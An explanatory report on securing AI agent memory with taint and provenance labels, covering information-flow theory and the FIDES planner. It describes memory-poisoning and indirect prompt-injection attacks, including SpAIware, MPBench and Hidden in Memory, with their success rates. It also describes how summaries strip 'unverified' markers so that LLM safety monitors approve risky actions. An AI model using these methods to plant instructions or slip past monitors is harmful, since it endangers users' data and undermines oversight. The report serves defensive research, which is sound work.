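# Taint propagation and provenance labels in AI agent memory

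## Agent memory, trust labels and the rule of inheritance

Taint propagation is a computer security technique in which software marks data from an untrusted source and copies the mark onto everything a program computes from that data. A later check can then identify which results an outsider may have influenced. Provenance is a fuller record of where an item came from and which steps produced its present form. Both ideas are decades old, and researchers now apply them to AI agents, programs in which a large language model plans a task and calls tools (such as a web browser, a mailbox or a payment system) to carry it out.

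Many agents keep a memory of text or records that they write in one task or session and read back in a later one. A single note may combine a user's wish, a line from an email and a sentence from a web page. After the model has summarised and merged its notes a few times, the wording may not show which part came from which source. A trust label is metadata, kept by the surrounding software, that records how far an item can be relied on. Labelling a user's message or a freshly fetched page is fairly easy, but labelling a new note that the model writes from several old ones is harder. The software needs an inheritance rule to compute the new note's label from the labels of its sources.

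### How planted text reaches a later action

*A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) divides the life of a memory into six phases, of which the first four matter most here. An agent writes a memory when the user tells it to remember something, when it summarises a dialogue, when it records what it saw on a page, or when it takes over a record from another agent. In storage, the system indexes the entries, compresses and merges them, and lets old ones decay. At retrieval, it searches for entries similar to the current request, by keyword or meaning, and adds them to the model's input. The model then plans and calls tools with those entries in its input.

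Consolidation, the rewriting of observations or older memories into a shorter stored memory, can change what the memory says. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) point out in *Always-On Agents* that it can delete the exact date or identifier that a later action needs, while the summary still scores well on recall tests. It can also make a claim sound more certain. In PASB, a test described by Lin and colleagues, a user makes a claim in one session and a fresh session later draws on the stored notes. Some of the notes stated the claim more firmly than the user had.

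In an indirect prompt injection, an outsider hides instructions in material that the agent will process, such as a website or a document. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, Microsoft, 2025) describes a user who asks an agent to summarise recent emails about a project and send the summary to a manager. One of the emails contains an instruction to the model, and a model that obeys it sends private mail to the attacker.

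In memory poisoning, a form of this attack, the agent stores the planted text and acts on it later. It reads a manipulated page during ordinary browsing and saves a summary. Days or weeks later, perhaps during an unrelated task, it retrieves the summary, which influences a tool call. A detector that inspects one turn at a time cannot connect the saved summary's source to the later tool call. At least one deployed product has had this problem. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, NVIDIA, several universities and elsewhere, describes SpAIware, a flaw in the ChatGPT app for macOS. An injection from an untrusted document or website left instructions in the app's Memories feature, and from then on the app sent the user's conversations to a server under the attacker's control. The paper argues that third-party text should never have been able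 to alter the feature, since it presumably represented the user's own preferences.

The success rate of such attacks depends largely on what is counted. AgentPoison, a 2024 attack, succeeded more than 80% of the time with under 0.1% of entries poisoned, but it assumes an attacker who can write to the store directly. InjecMEM needs only a single interaction with the agent. On a memory system called MemoryOS, it succeeded in 76.6% of the cases where the system retrieved the planted entry. The rate for retrieval and success together was 35.6%, which is closer to the risk a user actually faces. Lin and colleagues, who collect these numbers, warn that the studies use different protocols and denominators, so their rates can't be compared directly.

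Deleting the planted entry afterwards may not help much. In a study described in the same survey, agents distilled new skills from old ones. Removing the harmful source skills recovered little of the lost performance, and removing all their descendants as well recovered more, but not all of it. The flaws in the source skills had passed into the skills made from them, which is the practical argument for having derived entries inherit their sources' labels.

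### Labels, their order and the join

Denning gave the theory of such labels its standard form in 1976 in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, which addresses how a computer can keep secret data from leaking into public files. Her model has five parts: the places that hold information (files or program variables), the processes that move it, a set of security classes, a relation that defines which classes information may flow from and to, and an operator that determines the class of a result from the classes of its inputs. In today's common notation, A ⊑ B means that data labelled A may flow into a place labelled B, and A ⊔ B is the label of anything computed from data labelled A and data labelled B.

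Denning argues that under a few mild assumptions these parts form a lattice, an ordered set in which any two labels have a lowest label above them both. Flow has to be transitive: if data may move from A to B and from B to C, a ban on moving it from A to C would achieve nothing. The combined label must lie at or above each of its parts,

A ⊑ A ⊔ B and B ⊑ A ⊔ B,

since otherwise an input could not flow into the very result computed from it. It must also be the lowest label with that property: if A ⊑ C and B ⊑ C, then A ⊔ B ⊑ C. This is the join, the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as each of the labels combined.

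The join suits agent memory for two reasons. It gives the same result in any order, so a note that the model has merged ten times carries the label it would have had if the model had read all the sources at once. In Denning's model, the join also does not depend on the function that combined the data, so adding two numbers gives the same label as comparing them. The same rule covers summarising two documents, although Denning did not have that case in mind.

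Denning also distinguished two ways of attaching labels. Under static binding, a container keeps its label, and the system refuses any write that would violate the label order. A memory file reserved for the user's own preferences would work this way. Under dynamic binding, the label changes with the contents, so a note's label would rise when the model merges a web page into it.

Her examples concern secrecy. Integrity concerns whether data can be trusted to steer actions. In *Language-Based Information-Flow Security*, Sabelfeld and Myers (2003) credit the security researcher Kenneth Biba with observing that integrity mirrors confidentiality, because it keeps information from flowing in from the wrong sources while confidentiality keeps it from flowing to the wrong destinations. Under Biba's strict rule, a process may not read anything less trusted than itself or write to anything more trusted.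 A milder version, the low-water mark, lets the process read anything but lowers its trust level to that of any less trusted data it reads. After that, it may write only to places at or below its new level.

An agent that has to browse the web can hardly work under the strict rule. Designs that label a model's whole input by its least trusted part are low-water-mark policies, and they share a drawback with older ones. A process can lose write access to places it needs, and only a restart restores it. For an agent with memory, even a restart may not be enough, because stored notes can return in the next session.

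Papers differ on whether a higher label means more trust or less. In Biba's model, higher levels are more trusted, so combining two items gives the result the lower of their levels. Ray (2018), in lecture notes on computer security, notes that information flows from top to bottom in Biba's model and from bottom to top in Bell and LaPadula's classic secrecy model, and that the two are equivalent because top and bottom are relative terms. *Nonmalleable Information Flow Control*, by Cecchetti, Myers and Arden, uses two orders, one for permitted flow and one for trust. From here on, this report follows Costa and colleagues in treating a higher label as more restrictive. Trusted (T) therefore lies below untrusted (U) for integrity, and public (L) lies below secret (H) for confidentiality.

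### The Acme memory

Suppose a user tells her agent that the supplier Acme is paid on the 1st. The agent looks Acme up in a company registry, which gives its tax number, and on a web page, which gives its account number as ending in 4471. The agent then stores one sentence: "Acme is paid on the 1st, to the account ending 4471". The system's operator trusts the user and the registry but not the page. Only the user and her bookkeeper may see the payment date, but anyone may read the registry and the page.

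| Item | Integrity | Possible writers | Confidentiality | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's message: the 1st | T | user | H | user, bookkeeper |
| Registry: tax number | T | registry | L | everyone |
| Web page: account ending 4471 | U | page's author | L | everyone |
| Stored sentence | U | user, registry, page's author | H | user, bookkeeper |

For integrity, the join is T ⊔ T ⊔ U = U. Costa and colleagues also describe a finer integrity label, which is a set of everyone who may have written to the item. The join of these labels is the union of the sets. The last row includes the registry, even though the stored sentence does not contain the tax number, because the number was in the model's context when it wrote the sentence. Leaving the registry out would require evidence that the number did not affect the sentence.

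For confidentiality, the join is H ⊔ L ⊔ L = H. A finer-grained label lists the permitted readers, and the join is the intersection of those lists, so only someone who may read every source may read what was derived from them. The list gets shorter as the label gets higher. With the two labels written as a pair, the user's fact has (T, H), the page has (U, L), and the stored sentence has (U, H), which is the most restrictive label in the system and one that none of the sources had.

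The labels take effect at the gate, the check outside the model that allows or refuses a tool call. One basic policy in Costa and colleagues' paper permits a consequential call only when everything that went into it is trusted. Under this policy, the agent cannot use this memory to send money to the account ending 4471, which is the protection the user wants. But it also cannot use the memory to schedule a payment for the 1st, even to an account that the user has confirmed. The date is correct and came from the user, but it is tainted because it shares a sentence and a label with the account digits. Confidentiality produces the same effect in the other direction. The digits 4471 appear on a public page, but the agent may show its note of them only to the user and her bookkeeper.

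Storing the two facts in separate notes helps less than it might seem. The model still has the web page in its input when it writes "Acme is paid on the 1st", and a page that mentioned a new payment date could have led it to write the 15th instead. Someone can confirm that this did not happen by comparing the note with the user's message, but not by checking the labels alone.

### Explicit and implicit flow

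Copying the digits 4471 from the page into the memory is an explicit flow, Denning's term for a direct transfer of information from one place to another. In an implicit flow, the information passes through a choice the program makes. Her example is the statement "if a = 0 then b := 0". If b was not 0 at the start, anyone who looks at b afterwards can tell whether a was 0, even if the assignment never ran. To catch this, a system can keep a label for the program's current position, raise it to the label of the condition when the program enters the branch, and apply it to whatever the program assigns there.

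This does not cover the branch the program does not take. Denning works through a small program by J. S. Fenton with a secret value a and two public variables, b and c, which both start as false. The program first sets c to true if a is false, then sets b to true if c is false.

When a is true, the first step does nothing, so c stays false and public. The second step then sets b to true, and b keeps its public label. When a is false, the first step sets c to true and marks it secret, so the second step does nothing, and b stays false and public. In both cases b ends up equal to a, so a variable with a public label holds the secret. Denning shows that the leak still occurs when the two steps belong to separate processes that run one after the other, because the system discards the first process's label before the second one starts.

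Taint labels can also miss influence between an agent's sessions. Suppose a web page claims that Acme has stopped trading, so the agent never saves the note about paying Acme. The next session finds no note and makes no payment. The page caused this outcome, but there is no record to carry a taint label.

### Why a program's flow can be followed and a model's cannot

For ordinary programs, the remedy is to check the code before running it. Denning and Denning's *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow* puts this check in the compiler and shows that it can prove that a program's supposedly nonconfidential results do not depend on confidential input. This works because a program's operations are explicit in its source code. In the assignment e := a + b × c, the label of the right-hand side is the join of the labels of a, b and c, and no other variable contributes to the value.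 At a conditional, the compiler reads both branches, including the one that a given run will skip. As Sabelfeld and Myers explain, confidentiality is a property of all the paths a program could take, and monitoring one run gives information about only one of them.

A language model has no such text to inspect. It receives the user's message, the registry entry and the page as a single stream of tokens (word fragments), and each new token may depend on anything earlier in the stream. No line of code shows that the date came from the message and the digits from the page. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* lists disentangling such flows as an open research challenge. Comparing the output's wording with the sources is not enough, because "the first of each month" and "1st" share few characters, and a page can change what the model leaves out without contributing any words.

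Costa and colleagues therefore label a model's response with the join of the labels of everything in its input. This is safe because any influence on the response must have come from the input, though they acknowledge that it may be stricter than necessary.

### Label creep and the ways back down

An agent that keeps applying a rule that can only raise labels will eventually raise most of them. Sabelfeld and Myers call this label creep and judge that it makes purely run-time labelling too restrictive to be generally useful. Consolidation makes it worse, because merging ten clean notes with a tainted one produces a single tainted note, which then taints the next summary that includes it.

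Research on deletion suggests how fast taint can spread. LinEra, a system that Lin and colleagues describe, records every source visible to the model as a parent of the memory being written, and deleting a source makes its recorded descendants unreadable. In a trial on ten long conversations, with Qwen2.5-7B as the writer, forgetting 1% of the turns erased 73.0% of the derived memories when the model summarised whole sessions, but only 3.8% when it summarised four turns at a time. A cautious taint tracker would use the same rule of descent, so if those turns had been tainted instead of forgotten, most of the memory built from session summaries would have been tainted too. Ten conversations and one small model are limited evidence, but how much the model reads before it writes a note seems to matter at least as much as how much untrusted material there is.

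Practical systems therefore need ways to lower a label. *Attacker Control and Impact for Confidentiality and Integrity* (Askarov and Myers, 2011) uses the standard names: declassification relaxes a confidentiality policy, and endorsement relaxes an integrity policy. Some papers on agents say "elevation" or "declassification" where they mean endorsement. Cecchetti and colleagues define endorsement as treating information as more trustworthy than the information that influenced it, which is often unavoidable. Their example of a password checker needs declassification because its answer reveals a little about the secret password, and endorsement because the guess comes from an untrusted user.

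In the Acme case, the user might check the digits against a paper invoice and confirm them. The software would then endorse the account number, and the gate would let the payment through. Every such exception is a target, because an attacker who can influence the endorsement does not need to defeat the labels. Part of the theory deals with endorsements that an attacker cannot influence.

### Two meanings of an immutable label

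A designer who calls a trust label immutable may mean that the model cannot change it. The software around the model stores the label in a field that model output cannot write to, so a web page that claims to be "verified by the user" adds text to the input but does not change the label. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* likewise places the labels, and the machinery that propagates and enforces them, in the trusted computing base, which is the part of a system that must work correctly for the system to be secure. It leaves the model outside that base.

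The word can also mean that nobody can tamper with the record without leaving a trace. Digital signatures provide this, and so does a Merkle log, a chained record in which any later edit is detectable. The two properties protect against different threats. An intruder with access to the database could change U to T without involving the model, and a signature would expose the change. But a signature doesn't help if the model chose the label before the software signed it.

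Neither property makes the first label correct. If the tool that fetches the web page files its result under the registry's name, the account ending 4471 enters memory as trusted, with a valid signature and a label the model cannot alter. Lin and colleagues note that TMA-NM, a design that binds authority to authenticated origins, relies on the implementation to attribute those origins correctly. Even a correct label only records who could have influenced an item. Sabelfeld and Myers observe that a system can damage integrity without any outside contact, by computing something wrongly. If a model reads only the user's message and wrongly writes down "the 11th", the false memory is still labeled T.

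## How untrusted content outlives its warning signs in a summary

Most agents today lack reliable trust labels. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reports no robust mechanism in current systems for tracking where a stored entry came from. A later check can therefore use only the entry's wording, which a model has often rewritten by then. Several experiments from 2026 measure what this rewriting keeps and removes.

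### How planted text gets into memory

Dash and colleagues distinguish four channels into long-term memory. An agent may obey an explicit instruction to remember something. It may follow a standing rule in its system prompt (the operator's instructions to the model) to save whatever seems relevant. It may store the result of compaction, in which the model replaces the earlier part of a conversation with a summary when the conversation nears the context limit. Or it may turn a completed task into a reusable procedure, often called a skill.

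When an agent follows an explicit instruction to store text, it saves the text more or less as given. In the other cases, the model writes the entry itself, so the stored sentence may not appear anywhere in the source. Dash and colleagues list nine weaknesses that make these channels exploitable. One is that compaction prompts typically don't include an instruction to keep trusted and untrusted material separate, which makes it even harder for the model to tell sources apart.

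To test the channels, the researchers built MPBench, a set of 3,240 attack cases in settings such as email, files and web browsing. They ran it on two agent systems, OpenClaw and HERMES, both using the model GPT-OSS-120B. In each case, the agent first does an ordinary task on material containing planted text, and a judge model searches the agent's memory for that text or a paraphrase. In a later session, a user makes a related request, and the judge checks whether the planted text affected the agent's reply or tool calls.

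Dash and colleagues use "attack success rate" to mean the rate of successful writes to memory, whether or not the agent ever acts on them. They report later influence separately, as a share of cases where the write succeeded. Multiplying the two rates gives the share of all cases in which the planted text was both stored and followed.

| Planted text | OpenClaw: stored | OpenClaw: stored and followed | HERMES: stored | HERMES: stored and followed |
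|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command to remember something | 18.3% | 8.1% | 42.7% | 36.8% |
| Command that waits for a routine "yes" from the user | 67.9% | 9.4% | 76.0% | 70.5% |
| Claim repeated until compaction keeps it | 45.1% | 5.1% | 85.2% | 59.5% |
| False fact that fits the saving rule | 8.3% | 0.5% | 64.5% | 27.2% |
| Invented record of a past success | 31.7% | 3.7% | 73.3% | 26.0% |
| Task that yields a harmful skill | not applicable | not applicable | 58.3% | 36.0% |

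Both agents ran the same model, so the differences come from the software around it. HERMES saves more freely and loads its stored memory into the system prompt at the start of every session, while OpenClaw reads its memory only when the model calls a search tool. Saving freely and loading memory every session help an agent with long tasks, but they also make it easier to poison.

False facts, invented records and rigged tasks contain no suspicious command. For example, a network guide might mention, as ordinary procedure, that users re-enter their passwords at a certain outside address, and the agent saves this as useful knowledge. PromptArmor, the best overall of the four injection detectors tested, caught 84% of the attacks with explicit cues but only 43% of those without, at a false alarm rate of 1%. For text like this, the source may have been the only warning sign from the start.

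The study used only one model. For email, Slack and web pages, it gave the agent the planted text in a block marked as untrusted external data instead of having the agent fetch it. This setup is simpler than a real mailbox, but it also gave the agent a written warning.

### Memories that wait for a related request

In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) study false memories about the user that do nothing until a later request makes them relevant. The attacker controls only a document that the user shares with the assistant. The researchers paired realistic documents with 700 false memories, 500 about chat behaviour, such as a preference for a certain brand, and 200 about an agent's actions, such as where it should upload files. An automated search found reusable wording that induces the assistant to save the false memories.

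When models controlled their own memory tools, GPT-5.5 stored the false memory in 99.8% of chat cases and 91.5% of action cases. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most resistant of the six models, storing it in 64.2% and 6.5% of cases, respectively. The attack matters as much as the model, since an earlier method that hid the false memory in a fake user review succeeded in only 4.2% of chat cases on GPT-5.5.

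*Hidden in Memory* is best known for finding that poisoned memories caused the intended actions in 60 to 89% of evaluations, but two versions of its abstract describe this range differently. The version on the ICML 2026 conference page gives it for successful injections, and the version in the paper gives it for successful retrievals. The paper's introduction describes it in a third way, as a retrieval rate. The paper's results support "successful retrievals". The range covers only action cases in which the request was related to the false memory and the system had already put that memory into the model's input. Pulipaka and colleagues tested all models on the same sample of memories, rather than on the ones each model had stored, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 had stored too few to test.

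So the 60 to 89% measures how often a model acts on a false memory once that memory is in its context. For related requests, the choice between the two abstracts makes little difference, because the system retrieved 94 to 98% of the relevant action memories. Success rates for the whole attack, from the document to the later action, ranged from 3.0 to 66.0% across models on related requests, and from 41.0 to 73.9% for chat behaviour. On unrelated requests, the rate never exceeded 5%. Multiplying the 99.8% by the 60 to 89% would not give a valid overall rate, because the first figure comes from chat cases and the second from action cases.

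In a second set of runs, more relevant to summaries, a separate model called the memory manager read each exchange afterwards and decided what to store, as in the memory software Mem0. The manager received the user's question and the assistant's reply but never the document. False memories were still stored in 75.0% of the chat cases with GPT-5.5 as the assistant and in 86.4% with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The planted claim first had to influence the assistant's reply, and the manager then extracted it from that reply as a fact about the user.

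A labelling scheme that looks back only one step can mislabel the stored memory here. The manager's inputs were a message from the user and a reply from the user's own assistant, and both look trustworthy. The memory gets the right label only if the reply already carries the label of the document it drew on.

The choice of manager also made a large difference. When the researchers replayed the same transcripts through five small models as managers, Claude Haiku 4.5 stored the false memory in 24.3% of cases and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite in 63.8%. The more cautious managers often stored nothing, and others paraphrased the exchange but kept the attacker's meaning.

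### Hostility that a filter no longer sees

An obvious defence is to inspect memories for harmful content before reusing them. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested whether this works for toxic language in *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents*. They simulated online discussions in which several agents, all running GPT-4o-mini, replied to a post one after another. They ran each discussion twice with the same post, order of speakers and random settings, changing only the first responder's instructions, which were hostile in one run and constructive in the other. Later agents had neutral instructions and saw a running summary of the discussion along with the message they were answering.

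Detoxify, an open-source classifier, scored each message and each summary from 0 to 1, and the researchers treated anything from 0.5 upwards as toxic. Their main measure, the sub-threshold propagation gap (SPG), compares what follows a summary that the filter would have passed:

SPG(τ) = E[tox(vₜ₊₁) | tox(Mₜ) < τ, toxic] − E[tox(vₜ₊₁) | tox(Mₜ) < τ, neutral].

Mₜ is the current summary, vₜ₊₁ is the next message, tox is the classifier's score and τ is the threshold. "Toxic" and "neutral" describe the first responder's instructions. If the filter caught everything that mattered, the gap would be about zero.

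Across 200 pairs of discussions, every summary scored below 0.5, and summaries of hostile discussions averaged 0.085. Even so, the next messages averaged 0.141 after a hostile start, compared with 0.001 after a neutral one. In one example, the summary left out the insults but still described the exchange as a confrontation, and the next agent gave a hostile reply.

Part of the gap came from the message each agent was answering, which could itself be hostile. When agents saw only the summary, the gap was 0.097, but the average rise in toxicity over all later messages was only 0.012. These figures are hard to reconcile, because no summary exceeded the threshold and the condition in the formula should have excluded nothing. Based on these runs, the summary probably has an effect of its own, but the size of that effect is uncertain.

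When Wang and colleagues redacted or rewrote toxic messages before the software stored and summarised them, the gap fell to 0.0006 or less. When they applied the controls to the summary instead, it stayed between 0.086 and 0.103. They attribute this to summarising having already brought the hostile framing below the threshold at which cleaning starts. This is plausible, but the gap may also have fallen because early cleaning removes the insult from the message that the next agent reads directly, which late cleaning does not do.

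The result also depends on the model. With Llama-3.1-8B, the gap was only 0.015 before any intervention. Rewriting the memory alone reduced it to 0.003, and cleaning the transcript alone reduced it to 0.005, a difference within the margin of error. The evidence for cleaning first therefore comes mainly from GPT-4o-mini in simulated arguments.

Its relevance to false facts is even narrower. A hostile tone runs through a whole text, where a classifier can grade it and a summary can gradually soften it. The planted account number ending in 4471 from the Acme example looks equally harmless before and after a summary, so a toxicity filter would find nothing at either stage. Toxicity scores also cannot measure how many false facts survive a summary, since consolidation may delete a planted account number just as it deletes a genuine one. Cleaning the text first would require a detector that recognises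 the falsehood on arrival, and the best one in MPBench missed more than half of the attacks that had no explicit cues. The software can, however, label the page as untrusted on arrival without judging its content.

Planted instructions are closer to the toxic case. A detector can recognise a command addressed to the agent by its form, but a summary may rewrite the command as a statement, such as "the user prefers to upload files to this address", that has the same effect.

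### Claims that lose the word "unverified"

*Silence Is Endorsement* (Hu, 2026) examines how a summary can lose a warning without any attacker. Suppose an agent proposes to give a contractor temporary access to a company dashboard. A note records another agent's claim that the action is authorised, attributes it to that agent, the planner, and marks it as unverified. A language model acting as a safety monitor reads the note and approves or refuses the action. If a summary shortens the note to "this action is authorized", the monitor can no longer tell that the claim was unverified.

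Hu wrote 40 such actions, each acceptable with real authorisation and risky without it, and showed them to eleven monitors with four versions of the note. One made no claim, one marked the claim as unverified, one stated it bare, and one marked it as verified. The status-loss effect is the difference in approval between the bare and the unverified versions,

Δ_status = p_lost − p_visible,

where p_lost is the approval rate after the marker is gone and p_visible the rate with the marker in place.

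| Monitor | No claim | Marked unverified | Bare claim | Marked verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.3% | 5.2% | 60.1% | 60.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 75.1% | 8.9% | 97.5% | 97.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39.5% | 6.0% | 98.5% | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 77.0% | 48.0% | 99.5% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 4.0% | 99.4% | 99.8% | 100% |

The effect is 54.9 percentage points for Llama-3.1-8B and 88.6 for Qwen2.5-14B. These monitors approved a bare claim about as often as a verified one, which is what the paper's title refers to. Qwen2.5-3B failed differently, treating almost any mention of authorisation as permission whether or not the claim carried a marker. Six of the eleven monitors approved most claims even when they were marked as unverified.

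Ordinary processing fairly often removes the warning that a claim is unverified. Hu had two strong models judge whether 60 summaries and 250 compressed memory notes still conveyed this warning. It was completely lost in 10 to 13% of the summaries and in 36 to 90% of the memory notes, depending on the model that compressed them. Hu reports in the appendix that Llama-3.1-8B lost it in none of its 12 summaries but in 90% of its 50 memory notes. A model that keeps caveats when summarising may therefore still drop them when compressing memory.

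In a full chain of summariser, memory compressor and monitor, the three monitors tested approved between 57 and 81% of risky actions, up from at most 5% with the original marker in place. With that marker, however, the monitors also refused 47 to 100% of a set of 16 harmless requests, and after the chain they refused none. They had been reacting to an alarming word and could barely distinguish harmless requests from risky ones.

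The evidence is limited because most of the monitors are small, several date from 2024, and Hu wrote the 40 actions by hand. Removing the marker in the controlled test also removed the words that attributed the claim to the planner, so the test measured the effect of removing the whole phrase, not just the marker. The shifts were smaller on existing sets of harmful requests. For 754 harmful prompts from the WildGuard collection, average approval was 15.6% without a claim of authorisation. Even a claim marked as unverified raised it to 22.5%, and a claim with no marker raised it to 29.8%.

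### Why a warning in the text is a weak carrier

In all these experiments, a model kept the part of a text that could influence later behaviour and dropped the part that would have warned a later reader. The sleeper memories lost the outside document, the simulated discussions lost the insults that a classifier could detect, and Hu's notes lost the word "unverified". Wang and colleagues and Hu both call this laundering, and the PPMF project has measured its rate in consolidated memories. Laundering can happen without an obvious mistake by the model, because a summary is supposed to be shorter and a caveat can look expendable.

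A warning in prose works only if every model that rewrites the text keeps it and the last model reads it correctly. When Hu replaced a weak summariser with a better one, the warning's wording survived in 98% of cases instead of 59%, yet the monitors still approved 43 to 48% of the risky actions. The better summaries often stated the authorisation in the main sentence and put "Verification not available" at the end, where it no longer clearly applied to the claim. Adding a new tag to the end of notes that had lost theirs reduced approval by only 15 to 27 percentage points, in a sample of 15 notes per monitor.

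A warning stored as structured data can still be lost in a summary, because the model has to copy it like any other text. Hu also wrote the status as a field in JSON, a structured data format, and passed it through a summariser. Qwen2.5-7B preserved it in about 85% of cases and Llama-3.1-8B in 10%. When the status was written in plain prose, Llama preserved it every time and Qwen in at most a quarter of cases.

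Naming the source in the text is not enough either. Qwen2.5-14B approved 87% of the risky actions when the text said "requester-reported", compared with 16% when it said "unverified" under the same settings. Even when a monitor has the source of a claim, it still needs a rule about what that source may authorise.

The effects of stricter instructions to the reader varied by model. Hu told the monitors to accept only verified authorisation, which removed the status-loss effect in two Qwen models, but Llama-3.1-8B then approved only 2% of the harmless requests even when the note said they were verified. Pulipaka and colleagues found similar variation when they wrapped documents in markers for untrusted content and told the assistant to store nothing from inside them. In the chat cases, the false memory still got through 69.6% of the time on GPT-5.4 and 78.8% on DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with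 4.6% on GPT-5.5 and never on Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The monitors in Hu's test also could not check whether the word "verified" was genuine, so an outsider could forge it. Hu recommends keeping the verification status outside the text, as structured data attached to the specific claim. This amounts to a trust label, but Hu did not build or test such a system.

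## How FIDES labels a model's output with everything it has read

FIDES (Flow Integrity Deterministic Enforcement System) keeps trust labels in the software around the model, so they aren't lost when the model summarizes text. Microsoft researchers published it in May 2025. It is a planner, the part of an agent that decides when to query the language model, run a tool or answer the user. The model only proposes tool calls, while ordinary code attaches, combines and checks the labels.

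### The context label

In FIDES, designed by Costa and colleagues, every item has the pair of labels from the Acme table. Neither (T, H) nor (U, L) ranks above the other. Tools assign the labels. A mail tool, for example, can label a whole email or each field separately. Separate labels let the software trust a timestamp set by the mail server without trusting the body. The user's message and the system prompt start at (T, L) unless the operator chooses something stricter.

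In the simplest version, the planner stores the conversation together with a single context label. When a message with label ℓ arrives, the planner appends the message and computes

ℓ_context ← ℓ_context ⊔ ℓ.

It then sends the whole conversation to the model, and the reply takes the context label. If the reply requests a tool call, the call and each of its arguments take that label too. The software checks them against the tool's policy before anything runs. If the call passes, its result gets the label

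ℓ_result = ℓ_call ⊔ ℓ_arguments ⊔ ℓ_data,

where ℓ_data is the join of the labels of all stored data that the tool may have read. Anything the tool writes to storage gets the same label, and this is the inheritance rule for memory.

The earlier example of a user who wants her recent emails summarised and sent to her manager takes four messages:

| Message | Its label | Context label afterwards | What the software does |
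|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The user makes her request | (T, L) | (T, L) | Queries the model |
| 2. The model asks to read the emails | (T, L) | (T, L) | Runs the mail tool |
| 3. The mail tool returns the emails | (U, H) | (U, H) | Queries the model again |
| 4. The model asks to send the summary | (U, H) | (U, H) | Refuses the call |

The refusal at message 4 follows from the same policy for consequential calls as in the Acme example. It happens whether or not any email contains an attack or the model fell for it.

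A separate confidentiality policy allows data to leave only if everyone who receives it may read it. Costa and colleagues combined the two policies more leniently for sending messages in their experiments. The software allowed the call either if all recipients were permitted readers and the text contained no untrusted link, or if the agent had decided on the call in a trusted context. Under this rule, message 4 would go through if the manager had been a sender or recipient of every email. A planted instruction could then distort the summary, but it could not cause the mail to be sent to a stranger.

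### What the rule guarantees

The rule is safe because only the input can influence a reply. It remains safe however poorly the model resists injections, as long as the tools and their descriptions are trustworthy, the tools assign correct labels, and the user's messages express what she wants.

The formal guarantee for secrets is called explicit secrecy. Let d₁ and d₂ be two possible states of the stored data that agree on everything public and may differ in what is secret. Let g be the combined effect on that data of the steps the agent took in a particular run. Explicit secrecy requires that

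if d₁ =_L d₂, then g(d₁) =_L g(d₂),

where =_L means "agrees on all public data". If the same steps leave the same public data whatever the secrets are, no step has copied a secret into public view.

The definition holds the agent's steps fixed, but an agent chooses its steps based on what it reads. If it books a clinic appointment only when a private message mentions an illness, anyone who can see the booking learns something about the message. This is Denning's implicit flow, and FIDES does not prevent it. Costa and colleagues accept this leak because preventing it would mean forbidding nearly every publicly visible action after the agent has read anything secret. The guarantee also does not cover leaks through timing or mistakes that the model makes without an attacker.

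### Why one page restricts the rest of the session

The context label can rise but never fall. Once a web page enters the conversation, the software resends it to the model with every later query, so the page could influence any later reply. If the user has the agent read a news article and then, in the same conversation, asks it to pay her rent, the software refuses the payment call because it carries the label U, even though the payment has nothing to do with the article.

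This rule applies the low-water mark to a conversation, and it brings the same label creep. Other researchers have tried to loosen it by keeping only the labels of sources that influenced the reply. NeuroTaint, which judges by meaning whether information flowed, offers a comparison with FIDES. Costa and colleagues instead kept the untrusted text out of the planner's context.

### Hiding untrusted text in variables

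The idea goes back to a blog post by the software developer Simon Willison, *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023), which proposed splitting the assistant into two models. A privileged model takes the user's requests and can use tools, but it never receives untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text and has no tools. A controller between them, which is ordinary software, stores each piece of untrusted text under a name such as $VAR1 and gives the privileged model only the name.

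Willison called his own solution "pretty bad" because it is complicated to build and makes the assistant clumsier. Both his solution and FIDES also fail if someone tricks the user into pasting malicious text into the chat, since they trust whatever the user enters.

Google DeepMind's CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), released shortly before FIDES, develops the idea further. As Willison describes it, CaMeL turns the user's request into a program in a Python-like language and checks the inputs and outputs of each step, so that data goes only where it should. The program is fixed before the agent reads any data. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, point out that a CaMeL plan therefore cannot depend on what the tools return, whereas FIDES lets the planner read a variable's contents and accept the resulting taint.

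FIDES also hides less from the planner than Willison's design does. When a tool returns a result, the software shows the planner every part whose label is at or below the context label and replaces every other part with a variable. The context label doesn't change, since nothing more restrictive has entered the conversation. Just before a tool runs, the software replaces the variable names in its arguments with their contents, each with its own label.

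In the email example, the planner now sees only a variable, such as #emails. It has the isolated model summarise #emails, receives the name of a second variable, #summary, and requests a message to the manager with #summary as the text. The call and the recipient are trusted, but the text is not. A policy can allow this message because no email influenced the decision to send it or the choice of recipient. An email could still cause the isolated model to write an empty summary. To prevent that, the policy would have to require trusted text as well, and the agent could then never forward anything an outsider wrote.

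### What a yes-or-no answer can carry

In some tasks, the planner needs information from the hidden text. If a user asks the agent to check her mail and create a calendar entry for any meeting request, the planner needs to determine whether the emails contain one. It can call a tool that reveals the emails, which raises the context label to U, or it can query the isolated model and restrict the form of the answer, for instance to yes or no. The software enforces this restriction through constrained decoding, which limits the model to tokens that fit the required format.

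Costa and colleagues add the answer's type to its label. The types form an order by how much information they can hold:

bool ⊑ enum ⊑ string.

A bool is a yes or no, an enum is a choice from a fixed list, and a string is free text. A yes-or-no answer drawn from untrusted public mail gets the label ((U, L), bool). The answer is still untrusted, but a policy may accept it for a consequential action because an attacker can contribute at most one bit. This is a form of endorsement. Willison had made the same exception for answers from a fixed set of categories.

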